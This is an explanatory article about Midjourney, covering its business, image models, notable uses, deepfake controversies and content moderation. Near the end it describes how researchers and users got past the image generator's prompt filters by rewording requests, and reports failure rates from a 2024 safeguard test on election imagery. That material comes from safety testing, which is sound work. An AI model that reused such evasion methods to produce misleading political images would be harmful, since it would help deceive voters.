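# Midjourney: the company, its image models and the disputes over them

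## The company and its Discord service

Midjourney is a San Francisco company best known for a program of the same name that makes pictures from written descriptions. Such programs are called text-to-image models. Developers train them on pictures paired with text. The images, videos and captions from which a model learns are its training data. The user's description, along with any reference images and settings, is the prompt. Given a prompt such as "a lighthouse in a storm, in oils", the model composes a new picture from regularities in its training data rather than retrieving an existing one. How far its output can repeat particular works from that data is at issue in the copyright suits against the company.

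The company opened its service to the public as a test version, or open beta, on July 12, 2022. OpenAI had been admitting people to its image model, DALL-E 2, from a waiting list since that spring, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run. *Synthetic Images Everywhere*, a review of the year from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls 2022 the year the technology went mainstream. A few days into the beta, The Decoder, an AI news site, credited Midjourney with appealing artistic motifs, which the company had tuned its model to make. Unusually, people used the service inside a chat room.

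### A lab without investors

David Holz ran a hardware company, Leap Motion, before he founded Midjourney. In *‘An engine for the imagination’*, an August 2022 interview with The Verge, he said he had run a design business in high school, studied physics and mathematics at college, and begun a PhD in fluid mechanics while working at NASA and Max Planck. He dropped the PhD, moved to San Francisco and started Leap Motion, which sold a hand-tracking device that let people control a computer by gesture. Holz said he founded the company around 2011 and ran it for 12 years, but both figures can't be right because he was already testing image models for Midjourney by September 2021. Ultrahaptics bought Leap Motion in 2019.

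Leap Motion had been funded by venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and expect them to grow fast and then be sold or go public. Holz told The Verge that he left because he wanted something other than "a big venture-backed company". He funded Midjourney himself, without investors. He said the lab was under no pressure to sell anything or go public, and was meant to be a home for ten years of projects he found worthwhile.

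Holz could start Midjourney partly because developing an image model was relatively cheap. He would not disclose the company's own costs, but he estimated that a single training run cost about $50,000 and that a developer might need three, ten or twenty attempts to get it right. The total would be between $150,000 and $1 million, which is beyond most university departments but within reach of an entrepreneur who had already founded a company. Running the model for customers cost more than training it, but they were paying from early on.

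Holz told The Verge that the lab's purpose in generating images was to answer the question "how do we expand the imaginative powers of the human species?" and was not really about art or deepfakes. He compared the model to an engine. People kept walking after they had cars, he reasoned, and they would keep imagining after computers became better at it than nearly all of them. On this view, the machine has no will or stories of its own, and those come from the person typing.

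Holz once generated 40,000 pictures in a few minutes, then spent four hours looking through them and felt as if he were drowning. After that, he preferred to think of AI as water. He said most people picture AI as a tiger, an adversary that might eat them. Water can also kill, but it has no malice, and people learn to swim in it and build boats. The analogy suits a tool that waits for instructions, but it does little to address an illustrator's worry about losing commissions, because that worry is about how other people will use the tool.

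Holz predicted that within a year or two models would make high-resolution content in real time at 30 frames a second, though expensively. In ten years, he said, a games console would have a giant AI processor and "all the games are dreams". Midjourney's own products developed more slowly. *David Holz*, a TIME profile (Pillay, 2025), described Midjourney TV, a round-the-clock stream of clips a few seconds long, which the company launched in July 2025 using output from its first video model.

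### How the Discord service worked

Discord is a chat application whose users gather in communities called servers. Each server contains channels, or chat rooms. Midjourney ran its own server, where its bot, an automated account, answered typed commands by posting images.

A newcomer joined the server, entered a shared channel and typed /imagine followed by a prompt. The company processed the request on rented computers, and the bot replied with a grid of four pictures. Buttons under the grid let the user enlarge a picture or request variations on it, which arrived as another grid. Anyone in the channel could see the prompt, the results and the user's name, and could post their own attempt with an edited version of the prompt. Users could also send commands to the bot in a direct message or invite it to a server they ran themselves. The company was expanding that last option in August 2022,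 and Holz described the change as going from a Midjourney universe to a "multiverse".

The case for having people make images in a shared channel came from early testing. Holz said that when individual testers were told the machine could draw anything, they asked for a "dog" and, when pressed, a "pink dog", then lost interest. In a group, one person would say "dog", the next "space dog" and another "Aztec space dog", and by then everyone understood what the system could do. This is a founder's anecdote, not the result of an experiment, but it fits a real difficulty with text-to-image models, which is that an empty text box gives beginners no idea what to type. In a shared channel, they can learn from other people's prompts.

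Holz also had a practical reason for using Discord. Asked why Midjourney did not make an iPhone app, he replied that "people want to make things together", and that an app would have meant building a social network from nothing. Discord already had accounts, chat rooms and an audience, so a company of about ten people could put nearly all its effort into the model. Midjourney also got free publicity when users posted their pictures on social media. The Verge guessed in 2022 that readers who had never heard of Midjourney had probably seen its output in their feeds. Holz thought that putting a name on every picture made people behave better, although some users paid for privacy in order to make shocking images.

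The drawbacks of running the service through Discord fell mostly on users. Free accounts worked only in public channels, and customers had to pay more to keep their work private, which mattered to anyone drafting a design for a client. Finding one's own picture could mean scrolling past dozens of other people's, and finer control meant learning short codes to type after the prompt. The company, too, depended on Discord as its only outlet. If Discord went down or changed its rules, Midjourney's customers had no other way to use the service, and people who did not want a Discord account never became customers.

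Midjourney moved to the web in stages. At first, only people who had already made at least 1,000 images through the Discord bot could generate them on the website, so the first users admitted were those who had least trouble with Discord. Midjourney later dropped that condition, and in August 2024, around the release of version 6.1 of its model, it launched a full web interface while keeping the bot. The website's editor combined the tools for extending a picture, zooming out from it and redrawing part of it. The decision to build the website suggests that making images alongside other people was not the service's whole appeal. Their company seems to have been most useful to users in their first weeks.

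### Prices, users and revenue

In August 2022, new users got 25 free credits and then paid $10 or $30 a month, depending on how many images they wanted and whether the images would be private. By then, Holz was saying that the company was already profitable.

Almost every other figure from that summer also comes from Holz, and no outsider audited his figures. He told The Verge that Midjourney had a staff of about ten and that roughly a million people were on its Discord server. The Decoder reported his count of several hundred thousand customers, who were making millions of images a day on about 10,000 computer servers.

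Holz said that each image was made on a $20,000 server, which Midjourney rented by the minute. If that figure and the server count are both right, ten people were using roughly $200 million worth of hardware. Renting largely explains how the company could run a mass-market AI service without investors, because other firms had put up the capital and Midjourney paid them out of its subscription revenue.

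For revenue there is a press figure. The Information's *‘He Doesn’t Need VC in His Life’*, a profile of Holz, reported revenue of more than $200 million with just 40 employees, by which time the staff had grown fourfold from the ten of 2022. Because the two numbers come from the same report and describe the same stage of the company, it is fair to divide one by the other:

$200 million ÷ 40 employees = $5 million per employee.

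That ratio is extraordinary, but it makes the company look somewhat better than it is. Revenue is counted before the bill for rented computers is paid, and a business that spends its money on machines instead of people will always look good on this measure. The total is believable. At the 2022 prices, $200 million a year would take about 560,000 people paying $30 every month, or about 1.7 million paying $10, and the Discord server alone had a million members in its first summer. Midjourney is private and has no duty to publish accounts, so year-by-year figures would have to come from outside estimates.

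### Meta, and a scanner

Holz told The Verge in 2022 that Midjourney would be "a wide and diverse research lab" and that pictures were only what it was becoming known for. In August 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would license Midjourney's "aesthetic technology" for its future models and products. The two companies did not disclose the price, so how much of Midjourney's income comes from Meta is not publicly known. The licence did not change who owns Midjourney, and in June 2026 the company still described itself as a community-backed lab with no investors, according to *Midjourney unveils full-body medical scanner & spa* (Mitchell, 2026).

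That description appeared when Midjourney announced a medical division, Midjourney Medical, and a machine that is meant to image the whole body with ultrasound. A person stands on a platform that sinks into warm water at about 5 centimetres a second, and the body passes through a ring of half a million elements. Each element is the size of a fine grain of sand and can work as both a loudspeaker and a microphone. The elements take turns sending out sound while the others pick it up. Sound waves change shape wherever the density or stiffness of the tissue changes, such as from skin to fat or from muscle to bone, and thousands of computers use the altered waves to reconstruct a three-dimensional map of the body. The company aims for a scan of no more than 60 seconds, and the descent would take about 36 seconds for someone 180 centimetres tall.

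Customers would use the scanner in a spa with saunas and cold plunges, the first of which is due to open in San Francisco around the end of 2027. According to Mitchell, the company eventually wants more than 50,000 machines worldwide, together doing up to a billion scans a month. That is about 20,000 scans per machine per month, or one every two minutes, day and night. The company also thought early imaging might one day prevent 30% of all deaths and halve healthcare costs, but Mitchell noted that it gave no evidence for either number.

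Midjourney says the images from its ultrasound scanner look a lot like MRI scans and arrive nearly a hundred times faster. R&D World, a trade magazine, called the "CT" in the name "Ultrasonic CT" a category error, because CT scans use X-rays and this machine uses sound. It also objected to "MRI-grade", because MRI works with magnetic fields. The complaint about CT is weak, because tomography means building up slices from many measurements, and researchers were doing that with ultrasound well before Midjourney. For the MRI comparison, the physics matters less than whether a doctor would find the same things in both images. In its announcement, Midjourney showed sample slices of abdomens and thighs and planned research trials for the following twelve months.

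The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared Midjourney's ultrasound scanner when the company unveiled it, according to AuntMinnie's *Midjourney unveils planned ultrasound scanner with help from Butterfly*. Midjourney means to begin with maps of body composition and to send the agency test results as it works towards diagnosis. R&D World wrote that the first step could plausibly come under the agency's policy on general wellness products, which is lenient towards low-risk products that make no claim to detect or treat disease. Midjourney could open a spa on those terms, but it would need much broader permission from the agency before the scanner could start saving lives as promised.

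The project has moved beyond drawings, and the clearest evidence is Midjourney's spending. WinBuzzer's *Midjourney Goes Hardware* (2026) traced the project to a hardware team that the company formed in 2024. In November 2025 the ultrasound maker Butterfly Network (2025) disclosed that it had granted Midjourney an exclusive licence to its chip technology within a specified field of use. WinBuzzer reported the terms as a one-time payment of $15 million plus $10 million a year for five years, a total of $65 million. Butterfly Network said it could receive up to $74 million, but warned that it might not receive some of the payments if the project missed its milestones. Each prototype uses 40 of Butterfly's chip modules, and later versions should need many more. This is a serious commitment for a self-funded company, because the annual fee alone, before the cost of building any spa, is about a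 twentieth of the revenue that The Information reported.

The payments already show in the supplier's accounts. Butterfly Network (2026) named the Midjourney partnership among the main reasons its US revenue rose 57% in the second quarter of 2026. *Butterfly Network Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Hupp, 2026) reported on November 2 that Butterfly's chip-licensing division took in $11.1 million in the third quarter, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. The company's finance chief attributed most of the growth to Midjourney and two newly signed partners, but cautioned that such income would arrive unevenly because it depends on when partners reach their development milestones.

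## The image models from V1 to V8.2

Midjourney's subscriptions, which pay for the scanner, give users time on its image models. The company has replaced these models repeatedly since February 2022. It hasn't published a scientific paper on any of them or released their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so outsiders can use the models but can't inspect them.

Observers generally take Midjourney's image models to be diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation but charges 4x more* describes V8 as purely diffusion-based. The explanation that follows covers the standard method, and Midjourney's version may differ in ways outsiders can't see.

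### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. The developer takes an image from the training data and mixes it with random noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, written as a list of numbers, and ε is the noise, an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy image at step t is xₜ. The developer chooses aₜ in advance for each step, so that it falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When aₜ is 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The square roots keep the spread of the numbers about the same as the image fades.

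The developer then trains a neural network to predict the noise ε from the noisy image, the step number and the caption. Because the developer added the noise, the right answer is always available, and each round of training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. A network can only get good at this by learning regularities in pictures, such as how an edge continues or which shapes tend to go with the word "lighthouse".

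Generation runs the process backward. The program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes some of that and repeats, often dozens of times. To make the text count for more, many developers have the network predict the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without:

g = u + w · (p − u)

In this formula, p is the noise predicted with the prompt, u is the noise predicted with an empty prompt, w is the guidance weight and g is the estimate the program uses. The difference p − u is what the prompt contributes. If w is 0, the program ignores the prompt; if w is 1, it uses p unchanged; and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Raising w usually makes the pictures match the prompt more closely, but past a point they become less varied and their colours harsh. Midjourney has not said whether it uses this formula.

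### From V1 to V7

| Version | First release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | February 2022 | First model |
| V2 | April 2022 | Better people and animals |
| V3 | July 2022 | New model for the open beta |
| V4 | November 2022 | Training on Google's TPU chips |
| V5 | March 2023 | Photographic realism |
| V6 | December 2023 | Longer prompts, readable text |
| V7 | April 2025 | Better hands and textures, draft mode |
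| First video model | June 2025 | Moving clips |
| V8.0 (test) | March 2026 | Speed, native 2K images |
| V8.1 (test) | April 2026 | Cheaper 2K, a more familiar look |
| V8.2 | July 2026 | Bolder look, better personalization |
| V8.2 edit model | August 2026 | Editing by written instruction |

Midjourney followed V5 with two updates in 2023. V5.1, available by the middle of the year, applied more of the company's own styling to every picture, but users who wanted their prompts taken more literally could choose a "raw" variant. V5.2 had a new aesthetics system and could zoom out from a picture by generating its surroundings.

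Midjourney trained V6 from scratch over nine months. The model handled long prompts better and could put words into a picture if the user typed them in quotation marks, though short words worked best and a longer phrase might take many attempts. It also placed subjects off-centre more often than V5.2, and its four results for each prompt varied more. According to *Version*, Midjourney's guide to its models, V6.1 followed in July 2024 and was about 25% faster.

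V7 produced richer textures and fewer malformed bodies and hands. It also had a draft mode, which Midjourney said was ten times as fast as normal generation, and "omni-reference", a tool for putting the same character or object into new scenes.

The video model, which animates a still picture, takes much more computing than the image models. Subscribers get a monthly allowance of time on GPUs, the graphics chips that run the models. According to Midjourney's *GPU Speed (Fast, Relax, Turbo)*, four standard images use about 0.8 minutes of GPU time, four standard clips use 8 minutes, and four high-definition clips use 26 minutes. Subscribers on the more expensive plans can also make images, and in some cases standard clips, without using their allowance if they wait in a slower queue, but high-definition video always counts against it.

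### Where the taste comes from

The prompt "A cat in a field of poppies" leaves open the light, the breed, the camera angle and nearly everything else about the picture. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reported the company's explanation that its algorithms fill these gaps with their own "preferences", which generally reflect the combined tastes and biases of its users.

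Midjourney collects those tastes by showing people two images and recording which they prefer. Before V8, it held "rating parties" to collect these votes. According to *What is Midjourney V8*, a guide by the software vendor CometAPI, one party in February 2026 used prompts that asked for written text so that the company could tune the model's typography. Midjourney has not disclosed how the votes change the model. The usual method is to train a second model to predict which images people will choose, then adjust the image model to produce images that the second model scores highly.

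Users can change the resulting house style in several ways. Raw mode turns off the default styling. The stylize setting runs from 0 to 1,000 and defaults to 100. A style reference is an image or code that specifies the look to imitate, separately from what to depict, and a moodboard does a similar job with a collection of uploaded images. Personalization shifts results toward a user's taste, learned from their choices between images. When personalization is on, stylize controls how strongly it applies, according to Midjourney's *Personalization*. Users can also share their personalization with others through a short code.

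Personalization at first needed 200 ratings or likes. Midjourney later cut the requirement to 40 ratings, and its *Profiles and Moodboards* said a profile should be fairly stable by 200, although 2,000 would still improve it. The pseudonymous essayist gwern rated 5,445 pairs in about a week during the V6 period. Personalization did reduce what gwern called the "Midjourney look", with its profusion of bright colours and single centred figure, but ratings beyond about 400 seemed to bring no further benefit.

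According to gwern, the problem was the choice of pairs. If someone prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model, it is hard to tell whether they objected to the photograph, the swimsuit or the pose. Pairs would be more informative if they differed only in style, or if the system couldn't predict the outcome. A choice equally likely to go either way provides one bit of information, while one the system can predict with 95% confidence provides less than 0.29 bits. Another user replied that they had ranked some 2,000 mostly poor images and the profile had still captured their taste, so the method can work, though inefficiently.

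The more serious complaint was that ratings push the default look toward gloss. After hundreds of comparisons, gwern found it took deliberate effort not to click on the glossy, redundant picture. If tired raters all click on it, a model tuned to win the average comparison will drift toward such pictures. gwern's alternative was to train for the best picture out of a batch of 100, since a user who makes 100 pictures keeps only the best. That is harder to optimize and would probably mean tolerating more failures. This is one person's experience with V6, an old version, but the mechanism isn't specific to that version.

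### V8 and the price of detail

Midjourney opened V8.0 to testers on March 17, 2026. *V8 Alpha*, the company's launch post, said the model was about five times faster, followed detailed directions much better and could make 2K images (about 2,048 pixels across) directly instead of enlarging smaller ones. *Midjourney V8 Entering Final Testing Phase, Release Imminent* (2026), a post on a minor news site, reported that engineers had rewritten the code with the common toolkit PyTorch to run on GPUs instead of TPUs. The launch post called V8 "an entirely new model" but did not discuss the code or the chips, so the link between the rewrite and the speed is an inference.

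The best pictures were expensive. The HD setting took four times the GPU time of a regular job, and so did the highest quality setting, which spends more computing on the same picture for the sake of coherence. One setting enlarges the image and the other adds work, so the costs multiply. Midjourney's later prices imply that a regular V8.0 job took about one minute, which gives:

1 minute × 4 (HD) × 4 (quality) = 16 minutes of GPU time.

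That paid for one set of four pictures. The same allowance would have bought 16 regular sets, or 64 pictures.

Style references and moodboards also cost four times as much at launch, even though Midjourney was urging testers to rely on its style tools while it finished the default look. It soon made a cheaper version the default for both. Midjourney's *Relax mode for V8 Alpha* called this version "less accurate". The company's guides and moderators were split over which version was better, and Holz preferred the new one because it was more "fun".

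Midjourney released V8.1 to testers on April 14. An HD job now used 1.33 minutes of GPU time, a third of the previous amount, and standard images used 25% less, according to Midjourney's *V8.1 Alpha*. The company also removed the quality setting, which ended the sixteenfold charge. It had planned to make HD the default, but temporarily switched back to standard resolution to save computing power during a server move. By June, when V8.1 replaced V7 as the default model, Midjourney said a standard set took 4 seconds and an HD set 12. In 2023, even its highest-paying subscribers had waited about 30 seconds.

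Draft mode returned that month in a form that suits people who don't yet know what they want. It makes 24 small, rough images in half the GPU time of a standard job, or about one second per image compared with 12 for a standard image.

### Pleasing or literal

V8.0 followed detailed instructions well, but its default look was unfinished. V8.1 restored what Midjourney called "a consistent and familiar aesthetic in the spirit of V7". According to *v8.1... 😍😍* (Clarinet, 2026), a set of release notes for users, the new balance favoured aesthetics "at a small cost" to adherence, meaning how closely a picture follows its prompt.

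Tuning a model on raters' preferences can make it follow prompts less closely. Suppose someone asks for a plain office kitchen under fluorescent light. Most raters would prefer a kitchen with morning sun coming through a window, so a model tuned on their votes will tend to add the sun. That may delight an illustrator looking for ideas, but a designer who needed the fluorescent light has to work harder to get it.

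When Midjourney announced in June that V8.1 followed detailed prompts better, it was comparing the model with V7, so Clarinet's description can also be right. Neither Midjourney nor Clarinet gave measurements. V8.1 also shortens any prompt that exceeds its length limit, and Clarinet found that users couldn't see what had been cut, which is a problem for anyone who writes a long prompt to be exact.

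Midjourney went further in the same direction with V8.2 on July 24. It promised images that were more "bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh", with far fewer random duds, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's posts. The new model incorporated users' ratings of V8.1, and people building a personal profile got a larger pool of images to judge. In October, the company began addressing prompt adherence separately by testing a "Thinking Mode" that checks a finished V8.2 picture for wrong objects, layout, anatomy or text, then generates it again. Midjourney can keep its default images pretty if this second pass corrects the mistakes, but it was still asking testers where the mode helped.

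The edit model, released for testing on August 27, lets users change a picture by describing the change in words, redrawing a selected area or extending the canvas. They can also combine up to four reference images in a new picture, a feature that replaces omni-reference, as Midjourney's *Edit Model* explains. Until then, people editing a V7 or V8.1 picture relied on V6.1, a model from 2024. A September update confined targeted edits to the pixels the user selected, so that repeated changes no longer degraded the rest of the image. The edit feature has since come to Midjourney's anime models, made with the company Spellbrush. niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026), posted on November 24, recommends it for keeping a character consistent across scenes.

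### Against OpenAI and Google

In March 2026 The Decoder tested V8.0 with a deliberately awkward prompt that called for a monkey sitting on a tiger, with a horse riding an astronaut behind them. Midjourney did significantly worse than Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and The Decoder blamed Midjourney's design. The two rivals are hybrids that combine diffusion with autoregressive generation, which builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text and the pieces already made. This may well help a model get right who is riding whom. But Flux, a more direct competitor that The Decoder did not count among the hybrids, also did slightly better than Midjourney, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

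The March result comes from a single prompt, and every company except perhaps Flux's has since made relevant changes. OpenAI added a reasoning model to its image generator in April and reached GPT Image 2.6 in November, while Midjourney has released V8.2 and begun testing Thinking Mode. The result is therefore weak evidence of who is ahead in December. The test also measured how well the models followed the prompt, which is a weakness of Midjourney's, and did not measure whether people preferred looking at its pictures.

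Testing that would mean showing people unlabelled images made from the same prompts and counting which they chose. This is harder with Midjourney because, according to VidMuse's *Midjourney 8.2*, it has no public API through which a tester's software could request thousands of images automatically. Testers would also have to decide whether to use personalization. The company strongly encourages people to use it, and a comparison run on the default settings would leave out the feature Midjourney has worked hardest to improve.

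## What users made and what the company blocked

### The State Fair prize

In August 2022, two judges at the Colorado State Fair gave first prize in a digital art contest to a picture made with Midjourney, without realizing it was AI-generated. The entrant, Jason Allen, ran a tabletop game studio. *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (Roose, 2022) reports that he had started using image generators that year because he was curious how they would compare with the artists he commissioned.

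Allen started from the idea of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets. He typed a prompt, studied the four pictures that came back, changed the wording and tried again. Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* reported that he spent over 80 hours on this and made 900 images. The figures grew in a later lawsuit over the US Copyright Office's refusal to register the picture. There, as Allen wrote in his *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2024), he had entered 624 prompts, and he estimated the time by allowing one minute to generate each set of pictures and ten to review it:

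624 × (1 + 10) minutes = 6,864 minutes, or about 114 hours.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since 624 prompts at four pictures each would make 2,496 images. Having worked hard also helped Allen's case in the lawsuit. Even the lower figure for his time equals two full working weeks.

Jason Allen chose his three favourite images, retouched them in Photoshop, enlarged them with Gigapixel AI and had them printed on canvas. He paid $11 to enter each one and priced them at $750 each, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. The winner, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", shows figures in heavy robes in a baroque hall, looking out through a huge round window at a sunlit landscape. Allen submitted it under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney" in the emerging artists' division for digital art and digitally manipulated photography. The digital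 category had only 21 entries, and he won a blue ribbon and $300.

The fair's rules allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology "as part of the creative or presentation process", and its spokeswoman said Allen had disclosed enough. But the judges, Dagny McKinley and Cal Duran, didn't know what Midjourney was, so they couldn't learn from the label how the picture was made, even though it was accurate. Both said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. Saying otherwise would have been awkward, but the reasons they gave were about the picture itself. McKinley told Hyperallergic that the story drew her in, with the stage and the actors facing away towards another world.

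Allen announced the win on Midjourney's Discord server. On August 30 someone posted a screenshot on Twitter with a rude comment, and almost 90,000 people liked it. Another user wrote, "We’re watching the death of artistry unfold right before our eyes." As of September 2, nobody had filed a formal grievance with the fair.

Many of the angry replies accused Allen of cheating because the machine had done the work. The artists had a better argument about where the picture's look came from. Developers train image models on millions of pictures from the web, including pictures by working artists whose permission they never sought, and customers can then use the model instead of hiring those artists. A student who learns by copying other people's paintings becomes one more painter, but a model can serve millions of customers at once. Allen was the kind of client illustrators were afraid of losing.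 His method also strengthened their complaint, because he said he had compiled an encyclopedia of more than 700 artists, living and dead, to find the combination that would give him the look he wanted. Hyperallergic described this as training Midjourney, but users couldn't train the model, so he presumably put the names in his prompts.

Allen said that he had broken no rules and hidden nothing. He compared himself to a film director who decides what a scene should contain, rejects take after take because the cameraman keeps missing the shot, and knows when it is right. He noted that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue was 148, compared with his 624. On this view, Midjourney was a tool, like a paintbrush. Some artists agreed and likened it to Photoshop, and Roose recalled that many painters had once recoiled from the camera. Allen said that artists worried about their jobs should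 be angry with companies that chose to replace them, not with the technology or the individuals who used it.

This is a good answer to the charge that he did nothing. But the comparison with a director is weaker than it seems, because by Allen's own account Midjourney repeatedly failed to follow parts of his instructions, and he must have accepted many details he never asked for. His defence of the value of his own labour also doesn't address the artists' objection to the unpaid use of their work in training.

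The following year the fair required artists to disclose any use of an AI generator, which Allen called a "discriminatory mark". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023), artists used AI for 19 of the 55 digital entries. One of the 19 took third prize in the professional division. Allen entered again but missed the top three.

### Covers, books and mood boards

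Midjourney pictures had appeared in print before the fair. The Economist put one on its cover in June 2022, a month before the service opened to the public, and in August the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera published a comic that the writer Vanni Santoni had made with Midjourney. That December, Ammaar Reshi produced *Alice and Sparkle*, a children's book about a girl who builds a robot that becomes self-aware, in a weekend. He picked its 13 illustrations from many more attempts. Critics disliked both the pictures and the process. One artist's main objection, also raised at the fair, was that the model had learned from artists' work and styles without their consent.

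The journalist Charlie Warzel illustrated his newsletter in The Atlantic with two Midjourney pictures of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and readers said he was taking work from artists. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2022), Warzel pointed out that no human artist would otherwise have got the job, but he stopped using such tools for illustration because he didn't want to help set a precedent. He seems right that his newsletter took no work from illustrators, but if many editors used these tools, some would be replacing illustrators they used to pay.

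Professionals often used Midjourney in the early stages of a job. Holz said in 2022 that artists used it to mock up ideas for clients before starting work themselves. Architects made mood boards with it instead of searching Google Images, and advertising agencies used it and its rivals to brainstorm. A person still makes the final piece in these cases, but sketching early concepts is paid work too. The designer Marian Bantjes began using Midjourney in January 2023 and enjoyed its oddities. *Artificial idiot* (Bantjes, 2023) describes one of her favourites, a yellow seal with "crazy 1970s hair and weird snout".

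In 2024 a journal from the publisher Frontiers ran a paper with nonsensical Midjourney figures, including one of a rat with genitals far taller than its body. The journal retracted the paper a day after the pictures spread on Twitter.

It is hard to tell from such cases how much work illustrators lost to Midjourney. The cartoonist Matt Bors said that AI seemed to remove the need to hire an illustrator, but also that "the bottom came out of illustration a while ago", so an illustrator with fewer commissions in 2023 than in 2013 could not simply blame the software. Some artists objected to more than lost income. In January 2024 the cartoonist behind the webcomic *Cat and Girl* drew a strip about being named in a court document that listed some 4,000 artists whose work was used to train Midjourney. In a passage Willison quoted, the strip described a wish to make small things and put them into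 the world "without exploiting anyone" and "without being exploited".

### The fakes of March 2023

Other people used Midjourney to picture historical events that never happened. In March 2023, Isaac Stanley-Becker and Drew Harwell described in The Washington Post a web designer who put the original *Star Wars* cast at Woodstock. Another user made pictures of a fictional earthquake that devastated the Pacific Northwest in 2001, with rescue crews in the rubble and stunned children at Portland airport. Both men made the images for fun, and the web designer said he labelled his as AI-generated, but he couldn't control what happened to them once they were online.

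In August 2022 Holz told The Verge that "you can’t really force it to make a deepfake right now". He seems to have regarded Midjourney's painterly look as some protection against abuse. V5 largely removed that protection in March 2023, because its pictures looked much more like photographs and had fewer of the mangled hands that had helped people spot earlier fakes.

On March 20, five days after V5 came out, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used it to make 50 pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. Trump was expecting a real arrest at the time, and Higgins said in his post what he was doing. More than five million people saw the pictures, according to The Decoder's *Fake Trump images herald the deepfake era*. Later that week, a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket spread widely. Hetzner (2023) described it in *What is Midjourney?* as convincing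 enough to fool many people. Few people thought to check it, perhaps because the subject was trivial.

Higgins said that Midjourney then banned him without explanation. The company also blocked the word "arrest", and on March 28 it ended free trials. Holz blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse" and said new safeguards had not been sufficient. The Washington Post took this to mean that people on free trials were misusing the technology. But Fox Business' *What is AI image generator Midjourney?* reported that Holz had told The Verge about an influx of people opening throwaway accounts to get free trials, which is more a problem of computing costs than of fake images. Ending the trials would have helped with both, since anyone who lost an account would have to pay for the next one.

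### From banned words to an AI moderator

Until May 2023, Midjourney's main filter was a list of banned words. The system rejected any prompt that contained one, and users who kept trying could receive warnings or lose their accounts. The list covered sexual and violent terms and the names of some religious and political figures. Holz would not publish it. He said the company had blocked some words after complaints from users in particular countries. Users found that "Afghanistan" was blocked.

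Human moderators supplemented the list. Holz said in September 2022 that the company had 40 moderators, some of them paid, and that "40 people can see a lot of what's happening". By mid-2023 Midjourney reported 68 moderators and guides for 17.8 million registered Discord members, or about one for every 260,000. Most members were surely inactive, but at that ratio the moderators depended heavily on software and user reports.

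The most disputed entry on the list was Xi Jinping. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) described Xi as the only world leader whose likeness the company banned, and a prompt that worked for Joe Biden failed for Xi. Holz's first reason for the ban was to "minimize drama". He also argued that political satire is unacceptable in China and could endanger Midjourney users there, and that their access to the technology mattered more than other people's ability to joke about Xi. He denied that money was the motive. According to Fox News, he said the company imposed the ban only after users abused the tool.

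Sarah McLaughlin of the free-speech group FIRE, writing in Techdirt, accused Midjourney of censorship. Henry Ajder, a British researcher on AI fakes, told The Washington Post that the rule would restrict Chinese activists inside and outside the country, and that protecting Xi but not Western leaders was a double standard. Holz's argument has some force if a picture made in Florida can cause someone in Shanghai to lose access to the service. But it would justify the same protection for any government willing to threaten its own citizens, and the governments that made the worst threats would get the most protection. The Post also found the ban easy to evade.

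A list of banned words ignores context. Blocking "arrest" prevents a fake picture of a politician in handcuffs, but it also prevents a medical illustrator from requesting a diagram of cardiac arrest. In May 2023 Midjourney introduced an AI system that evaluates the whole prompt. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, the system first scans the prompt quickly, and users can object if their prompt triggers an alert. A plain portrait of Xi could now go through, but a picture of him under arrest could not. The same restriction applied to other leaders, which addressed part of the complaint about double standards. The film studios now suing Midjourney argue that it could use such filters to block their characters too.

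Judging the whole prompt requires the system to recognize malice, and it missed some blatant cases. In 2023, *AI image tool Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist images*, a report by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, identified 100 public prompts that had produced such pictures. The pictures included antisemitic caricatures and invented scenes of George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, committing crimes. At least one dated from June, after the new system arrived. The researchers searched specifically for bad examples among millions of prompts, so the count doesn't show how common they were.

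### The 2024 election

The next year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) measured how often the safeguards on four image generators failed. It wrote 40 prompts about the US presidential election. Half asked for compromising pictures of Biden or Trump, and half for pictures that could support false claims of fraud or voter intimidation. Researchers tried every prompt on each generator, for a total of 160 runs. They entered each prompt as written, then tried rewording it to get past the safeguards. A run counted as a failure if either attempt produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three researchers judged realistic and misleading.

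| Tool | Failures, candidates | Failures, voting | Failures, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| Stability AI's DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

The overall failure rate was 41%. Midjourney had the worst result because of its images of candidates. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked all such images, while Midjourney had no rule against depicting politicians. On images about voting, Microsoft's Image Creator did worse than Midjourney. (DreamStudio's figure for candidates was calculated from its other two figures.)

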